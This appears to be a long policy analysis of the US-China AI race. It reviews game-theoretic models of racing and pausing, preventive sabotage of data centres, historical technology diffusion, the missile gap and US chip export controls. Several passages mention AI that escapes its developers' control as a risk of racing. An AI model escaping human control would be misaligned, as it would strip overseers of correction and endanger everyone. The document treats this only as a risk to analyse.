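Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so it gains if distillation stops and if the government promotes American AI abroad. Tighter controls could also leave more chips for American buyers. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), attributed Anthropic's paper to anxiety and complained that it offered tougher measures instead of dialogue.

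Anthropic's motive is a reason to check its claims, and some are easy to check because outside analysts estimate chip production and government institutes test the models. The gap in chips is at least as large as Anthropic says. The contribution of distillation is much harder to verify, so Anthropic's claims about it deserve less weight.

The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier date than Anthropic does and wants Anthropic and its competitors to stop, so the near date can't be only a sales pitch. But the project's latest forecast depends mostly on METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic, so the two dates are less independent than the organizations' opposite advice suggests.

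## Models of races, leads and closing windows

People who expect decisive AI in 2027 or 2028 disagree about whether a country should try to win or try to stop. Economists, philosophers and strategists have built formal models of that choice. The models contain no calendar dates, but they help explain when a deadline makes competitors careful and when it makes them hurry.

### Racing to the precipice

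Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

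A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When µ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

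s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition. If the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts the chance to 40%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader takes no risk.

The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the authors' formulas with µ = 2.

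| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is then probably good enough to win without taking risks. Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', since a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

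If this model described the United States and China, publishing measurements of the lag between their AI systems would make the contest more dangerous on average. But its teams choose only once, so they cannot pause, respond to each other or punish a rival that breaks a promise. The model also excludes the case that worries people most, in which a disaster is worse than the victory of a hated rival.

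### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause, and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

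The table shows how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. The figures come from the paper's formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and that states are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. The leader in the table has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | Evenly matched states | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other state pauses | 1.6 | at any cost | 3.6 |
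| Pauses even if the other state races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader more cautious and the follower less so, and which effect matters more depends on how bad both states think a catastrophe would be (C). At C = 5, evenly matched states might both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other, but if one has a clear lead, both pause. At C = 2, evenly matched states could still agree to pause, but if one has a clear lead, it pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it.

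Technical uncertainty also favours restraint. If the model's measure of it doubles, the figures for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. By this logic, leaders who treat 2028 as a settled date for superintelligence are more likely to race than leaders who think it might take another decade or prove impossible.

"Pausing" here means developing carefully instead of carelessly, since one state still wins safely even when both pause. A true moratorium would also delay the benefits, which makes it less attractive than these figures suggest.

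### Restraint after a race has begun

Roussel and colleagues find that fear of a catastrophe can stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it cannot once the race is under way. Take some invented numbers. General AI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deployment carries a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each country D. A country that expects its rival to deploy compares:

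deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2D

letting the rival deploy: −0.2D

Deploying first is better than waiting by 80 however large D is, because the country faces the same expected loss from the disaster either way. If D is 1,000, the country expects to lose 120 by going first and 200 by waiting, although both countries would lose nothing if neither deployed. Tan calls the conditions in which countries knowingly deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse. He proposes making the deploying country liable for damage or sharing the prize, which reduces the gain from being first.

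The cancellation depends on the rival deploying no matter what. If there is an even chance that the rival will wait when the first country waits, the average loss from waiting is 0.1D. At D = 1,000 that is 100, which is better than losing 120, so the size of the disaster matters again. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race starts and a severe enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable.

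*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI, each of which can change its speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company's speed is between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster becomes possible once the better company's AI gets ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

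The outcome depends on λ, roughly the rate at which disasters would occur if both raced:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research advancing at half the maximum speed of AI development, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at 90% of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at a fifth of the risk.

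In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its best AI system for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, the companies keep to a safe pace only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals can increase the danger, because their teams can use it only to decide how far to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding. Their model is more relevant to governments that want an agreement, and for those governments measuring a rival's progress is worth the risk.

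### A lead as time for safety

In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of spending part of a "healthy lead" on safety and Anthropic's view that a close race weakens safety.

Whether a lead gives the leader enough time to pause also depends on how far safety research has fallen behind. If AI is one year of full-speed development ahead of safety research, which advances at half that speed, the leader would have to pause for two years. A follower that started eight months behind and kept racing would draw level after eight months, and would then have to stop for the other 16 for safety research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader far enough ahead of safety research never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

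Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether the American government would use the lead this way. Aschenbrenner assumed that it would make safety an important goal, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. He also assumed that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept American safety rules.

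### Closing windows and preventive action

Students of international relations since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. A state in decline may prefer to fight a rising rival now rather than face a much stronger one later. The rising state could promise not to abuse its future power, but it has no convincing way to bind itself. The declining state therefore has a closing window in which it can still stop its rival.

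If a state considers only its own security, it has reason to strike when:

chance of domination if it waits × chance that a strike prevents it × harm from domination > expected cost of the strike

If both chances are 50%, the state would accept losses of up to a quarter of the harm it fears. If it sees only a 5% chance of domination, the limit falls to 2.5%. An American target year can therefore also be a deadline for Beijing. The more convincingly American officials argue that their country will have a decisive lead in 2028, the more reason China has to act before then.

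In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of preventive attack to AI, citing Cold War proposals to strike Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. They argue that a secretive American crash programme would be easy to see from space and that China would not wait for it to succeed. China could steal or sabotage the AI, hack the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think the threat of sabotage could deter any country from trying to dominate the others. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

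Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Those assumptions give China a strong reason to stop an American project. The United States could avoid that danger only if China had not noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it might win. But if China had not noticed, it would not be racing, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. If China thought it might win, it would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

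Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see less risk of being dominated. Cyberattacks may fail to stop a large programme. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over an apparently harmless activity would be extremely dangerous. They still think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

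Rivals are more likely to respond to an American lead by hurrying, copying and stealing than by attacking, because those responses have much smaller downsides. They also shorten the lead.

### Can a lead become permanent?

A target year matters most if the country that leads in that year stays ahead for good. At a discount rate of 5%, an advantage that lasts forever is worth about 20 times as much as one that lasts a year. Even a 10% chance that a one-year lead becomes permanent would nearly triple its expected value. That chance also makes losing worse, which gives a rival more reason to interfere.

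Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the argument that a lead in AI could become permanent. In this argument, once AI does most AI research, progress compounds, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the rest of the world. It could easily disable its rivals' defences and shut down their AI programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

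If two countries follow the same path of AI progress with the same resources, the follower reaches each level the same number of months after the leader, even if progress compounds. But if AI speeds up research tenfold, the leader makes 80 months of progress at the old pace, or almost seven years' worth, during an eight-month lag. The follower gets the same speed-up eight months later, when its own AI takes over its research. To stay ahead permanently, the leader needs something more, such as a growing advantage in chips, or it must use those eight months to stop the follower.

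Theft could end the lead at any time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. Distillation can also shorten a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. A country might need to be 15 steps ahead rather than one, and rivals would have time to respond as its lead grew.

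Military use takes time as well. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, while other sceptics point out that new weapons still have to be procured and produced. A faster leap would also make the AI harder to control, and if the leader lost control, no country would have the advantage.

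In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By December 2026, the best Chinese models were still only months behind. The prediction could still come true, because it concerns later generations of models, and METR's findings at Anthropic make automated AI research more plausible than it was in 2025. But evidence that AI speeds up research does not show that a leader could keep its methods secret, control what it built and turn it into military power within a few months.

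### The case against racing and the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if general AI is near and could give its owner a decisive advantage. Racing raises several risks, including AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever controls it and preventive war. Technical safety research mainly addresses the risk of losing control. Laws, treaties and institutions have to deal with much of the rest, and they take time. Racing also weakens safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests that find a dangerous model are also of little use if the country will not stop.

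The table compares their payoffs with Katzke and Futerman's. The numbers are illustrative, and mainly their order matters.

| Result for one country | The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | The same payoffs after their objections | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

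With the payoffs in the case for racing, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, racing is no better than restraint against a rival that holds back, but it is still better against one that races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Their conclusion therefore depends on being able to change what the rival does.

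They think a country can influence its rival's choices, because its own racing makes the rival more likely to race, while inspections and sanctions make cheating less attractive. In July 2025 they saw little sign that a race between governments had begun. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence, and they cited American sales of H200 chips as evidence that Washington was not consistently racing either.

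Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and the best reply to them addresses that case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, whereas the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so it can't show that racing is worth the risk, but it does describe the pressure on a government that can't verify what its rival is doing.

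Katzke and Futerman's example strengthens the reply because it includes catastrophe. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back.

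The dispute is therefore largely about how much American restraint would change China's behaviour, which none of these models estimates. Negotiators would need time to find out, and a government that believes it must act by 2027 may not give them enough.

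## What earlier technologies and arms competitions suggest

A lead in AI matters only if a country can turn it into wealth or military strength before its rival catches up. Countries usually took decades to do this with earlier technologies as broad as AI. The rivalries over Soviet missiles around 1960 and Taiwan today also show how people can mistake an estimate of what a rival could do for a forecast of what it will do.

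### Ding's industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding's doubts about Anthropic's 2028 paper come from his historical research. The Elliott School's summary of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* says he combined case studies of past industrial revolutions with statistics to find out why some countries adopted new technologies at scale better than others. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, come to be used almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only after people have changed much else around them.

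Ding tests two explanations of how such technologies change the ranking of great powers. In the older one, a country pulls ahead by dominating a fast-growing industry while it is young, so the early years decide the contest. In Ding's own explanation, the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology through most of its economy. That takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers.

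Ding's cases are the British industrial revolution, the American rise of the late 19th century and the computer age. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes before 1914, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing through many industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. Ding thinks Japan fell short because American firms of all kinds put computers to use faster.

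Three cases are a small sample, and they concern economic leadership over generations, so they can't rule out a decisive advantage that lasts two years. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power almost at once, without spreading through any country's economy. Ding responds that AI resembles electricity more than the bomb, and he has studied how electricity affected armed forces.

### How electricity changed armed forces

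Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, traced the military uses of electricity from the 19th century to the Second World War and beyond. They expected a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces late, through many small applications and through greater industrial output. They compared electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same period but had few uses outside the military. The table shows some of their dates and the intervals calculated from them.

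| Technology | First military use | Widespread use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of guns, British navy | early 1870s | half the battle fleet by 1914 | about 40 years |
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | a patchy global network by 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio, military aircraft | 1916–1918 | the whole German air force in 1938 | 20–22 years |
| Submarines | 1900 | all leading navies by 1913 | 13 years |

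Organisations caused much of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Factories were also slow to reorganise around electricity. Replacing the central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the big gains came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant. Electricity brought rapid growth to American manufacturing in the 1920s, about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

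The table supports Ding and Dafoe's conclusion less firmly than they suggest. British naval radio spread almost as fast as submarines did, so a single application of a general-purpose technology can spread quickly. The full range of applications took much longer. A single application can also matter a great deal. British codebreakers used intercepted radio messages to track German ships, and Ding and Dafoe cite a judgment that radio intelligence did more than anything else to defeat the U-boats of the First World War. AI that breaks into networks could also spread quickly and have a large effect.

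People at the time were bad at guessing which applications would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than most to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That same year, Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in war, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on the success. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that a lagging country can catch up just by copying a general-purpose technology. Other scholars expect commercial technologies like AI to spread quickly to most armed forces and narrow the gaps between them.

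### China's diffusion deficit

In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them after their invention (diffusion). He sorted the indicators behind the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion groups, then averaged each country's world rank in each group. For example, research spending by top companies counts towards innovation, and links between universities and businesses count towards diffusion.

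| | Innovation | Diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 places |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15 places |

The United States and China were nearly level in innovation. Ding found the same Chinese weakness in AI education. In 2020–2021, 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 Chinese universities. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* adds regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people to the causes. In 2026 he wrote in ChinAI that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

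His figures are getting old, and the result depends on how he sorted the indicators. He listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports 2,027,200 factory robots at work in China in 2024 and 393,700 in the United States. China has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is smaller than fivefold. Still, the total shows that China can spread a technology when its manufacturers want it. The State Council's AI Plus targets for AI use in 2027 and 2030 suggest that Beijing takes the problem of slow adoption seriously too.

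Surveys show lower AI use in China than in the United States, but the size of the gap is unclear. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates, based on activity on Windows computers, that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that these estimates are less certain for parts of China. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reports much higher figures for the end of 2025, 54.6% of working-age Americans and 42.8% of all Chinese. The Chinese figure includes children and the old, so the true gap is narrower than these numbers suggest. There may be no gap among businesses, as a McKinsey survey cited by CSIS found that 57% of organisations in North America and 56% in Greater China used AI.

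Ding told the commission that his argument is about long-run economic growth and applies less to military power or control of supply chains. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about diffusion and still fear a Chinese cyberattack in 2028.

### Whether AI will spread faster

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies, and reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Electricity needed power stations, wiring and new factories, whereas anyone with a computer can use AI as soon as a company releases it.

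AI might also do some of the work of its own adoption. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. A new employee needs months to learn how a company works, but an AI could read all its messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Employers could also copy a model that had already proved itself instead of risking an unknown hire. Steven Byrnes, quoted in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and says human-level AI could do the same.

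This argument implies that today's slow uptake is weak evidence of how fast better AI would spread, and that today's AI is further from human ability than its makers suggest. Anyone who uses the argument to shorten their estimate of the second delay should therefore probably lengthen their estimate of the first. The comparison with immigrants is also imperfect, because immigrants join organisations that already have rules for employing people, while few companies have settled who is responsible for an AI's mistakes.

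Amodei, who has strong reasons to expect fast adoption, took a position between Patel's and Ding's. He expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast". Any developer can easily install Anthropic's coding tool, but large companies adopt it months later than start-ups because their lawyers, security staff and compliance departments have to approve it first.

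If AI needs a quarter of the 40 years that electricity took in American factories, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the large economic effects will begin in late 2032. For them to begin in late 2027, AI would have to move eight times as fast as electricity did. Counting from the coding agents of early 2025 instead would add more than two years to both dates.

### AI use and output in 2025 and 2026

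The number of AI users has grown much faster than it did for the earlier technologies Ding studied. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population, and 31.3% of America's, used AI in the first quarter of 2026. In China, the number of users rose from about 249 million to 602 million during 2025, according to the newsletter.

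But many of these people use AI only a little. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology with a speed limit at every stage, cites an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points. This works out to a gain of about 25% during the hours when people used AI, so the overall gain was small mainly because they used it for so few hours.

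Software is the best place to look for a larger effect, because programmers adopted AI first and leave public records. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, where most public code is kept, and estimated that 16–23% of them used coding agents, which became common only in the first half of 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public code changes credited to AI in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. It cautions that such counts don't show how much usable software resulted.

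In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate how AI tools affect output. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but finished only 30% more releases.

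The explanation they favour is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. For a single stage of work in which the two count equally, this gives:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, output is 1. Raising AI's part to 2.8, the increase they found in code changes, raises output to 1.24. Raising AI's part without limit would bring output only to 1.26. In this simplified version of their model, developers already have nearly all the possible benefit from faster coding, and further gains must come from AI that also takes over reviewing.

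Users have benefited even less. New apps multiplied from the middle of 2025, most sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers examined. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or whether people haven't found them yet. They also couldn't observe the software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have helped most. Their paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger agents released since.

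For target years, this means that AI use can spread in three years, but the economic effect comes later, once people and organisations have adapted, except in work that AI can do from beginning to end.

### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival's technology before. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding writes that the Soviet Union of the 1960s looked like a technological juggernaut because it spent heavily on research and trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One comparison across nine fields ranked it best at pioneering new technologies and worst at adopting them. The most expensive misjudgment of the period was about missiles and included specific dates.

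After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Gaither committee, a panel of advisers, warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. In December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958, they judged that it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. These were estimates of what Soviet industry could build. In public debate they became a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy campaigned on in 1960.

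By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The figure of 500 for that year was therefore at least 20 times too high. The first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, and Soviet leaders had built only a few while they waited for a better one.

The United States had meanwhile committed to a large build-up. The Gaither committee wanted about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, much of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower refused most of it but asked Congress in January 1958 for about $1.3 billion more, largely for missiles and for protecting the bombers. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. Kennedy sped up the missile programmes anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.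 It would have built some of those without the scare, so the wrong date can't account for the whole cost.

The Soviet Union passed 500 intercontinental missiles in about 1967, some six years later than US estimators had predicted. They were right that the Soviet force would grow that large, but the error in timing mattered greatly to a government deciding what to buy in 1958. They wrongly assumed that a rival would build as much as it could as soon as it could. People who claim that China is racing to superintelligence because it has the engineers and the ambition make the same assumption.

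Setting a date too late does more harm with AI than with missiles. A stock of missiles doesn't help anyone design the next missile, but AI already speeds up AI research, so a government that prepares six years late may find it harder to recover. Recent errors have also often been underestimates, including superforecasters' expectations for AI and the US Commerce Department's count of Chinese AI chips. AI estimates are harder to check as well, because satellites can photograph missile launchers but can't show what a model inside a laboratory is able to do.

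### Taiwan and 2027

The year 2027 entered the debate about Taiwan because it is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, for which the Chinese Communist Party's leaders set a modernisation goal in October 2020. Their public statement gave no date for an attack on Taiwan. The following March, Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become evident this decade, "in fact, in the next six years". Commentators began to call the period up to 2027 the "Davidson window".

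American officials then tried to explain what the date meant. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, told Congress in June 2021 that the goal concerned capability and was not a decision to attack. In February 2023 William Burns, the director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade then or in any other year. The warning was repeated more widely than the caveat. A month before Burns spoke, a US Air Force general, Mike Minihan, had told his officers in a memo that he had a gut feeling they would fight China in 2025.

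That year passed without a war. In December 2025 the Pentagon still said in its annual report on China that Beijing expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged in their yearly threat assessment that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about ability and the second is about intentions.

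A readiness goal marks when a dangerous period may begin, and most of the risk can come after that date. Suppose that from 2027 onwards there is a 3% chance each year that China attacks Taiwan. The chance of an attack within ten years is then about 26%, so Taiwan has good reason to prepare for 2027 and to stay prepared afterwards. In an argument about AI leadership, the date usually marks the end of a period in which action is still useful. It is therefore a mistake to treat one kind of date as urgent because the other is, even when the year is the same.

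The comparison also fails because the decision to act is different. An army that is ready to invade can wait for years, and its leaders must choose a war with enormous risks, whereas a company that has built a better AI model will normally use it at once, at least in its own research.

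## How time horizons have shaped policy

Since 2022 the US government has tightened China's access to AI chips, loosened it, and begun to tighten it again. Forecasts of when decisive AI will arrive only partly explain these changes. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials in the Biden administration came to think general AI might be close, and they wanted the United States to have it before China did. But none of the government's main decisions sets a year by which the country must win, and in 2025 and 2026 relations with Beijing influenced chip policy more visibly than any forecast did.

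### From a fixed margin to the largest possible lead

Before September 2022, the United States aimed to stay a limited distance ahead of its rivals. According to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the country blocked a sale to China if the technology had a likely military use or if America would lose its advantage by selling it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped this approach in a speech on 16 September, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He called it a "sliding scale" that had kept the country only "a couple of generations ahead", and said America now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Kevin Wolf, a former export-control official, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

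The two approaches diverge quickly. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. If China may always buy chips that are two generations old, the best American chips stay four times as fast as the ones it can buy. If Washington instead freezes the limit, the gap keeps growing:

gap = 2^(generations since the limit was set)

After five generations it is 32-fold, less whatever progress China's own chipmakers have made.

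The new aim has no end date and does not specify which year's lead to maximize. That matters if a measure widens the lead in 2028 but narrows it in 2035.

Sullivan gave the speech at a summit held by SCSP, which had just published the report that set its 2025–2030 window (Boston Global Forum, 2022). But there is no direct evidence that the window led to the policy. Sullivan's stated reason was the "foundational nature" of chips, which would justify a large lead in any decade. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, point out that he set the same aim for biotechnology and clean energy, so a forecast about AI can't have been the whole reason. In a later essay, Sullivan wrote that American policy towards China had long been based on the assumption that America's lead would last, and that this had proved wrong.

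The chip controls followed three weeks after the speech, on 7 October. As *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains, all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, so Washington could also stop foreign manufacturers from supplying China. That month, the NZ Herald linked the timing to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had given Washington a chance to test economic weapons and made an attack on Taiwan seem more real. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) observed two months later that people had discussed the scope of the controls at length but their timing less. One trade-off was between acting alone immediately and taking longer to bring allies along.

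*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives forecasts a larger role and says that worry about general AI partly drove Biden's policy. Citing Wired, it traces the controls to a few officials with ties to research on AI and its risks, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the NSCAI. Their backgrounds make an influence plausible, but they do not show why Biden acted in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The article also says the government restricted model weights that month, but those controls came in January 2025.

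The evidence is better for the next two years. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT's release, officials came to believe that general AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. It quotes Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior staff in January 2025 and found that every move aimed to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". So by then, the administration was explaining its actions partly by when it believed general AI would arrive, at least in private.

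### A Manhattan Project for general AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, issued a set of recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their orders its highest priority.

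The commission proposed a race to general AI but set no target year. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". However, China's published plans set no date for general AI, and nobody had shown that a Chinese programme to build it existed.

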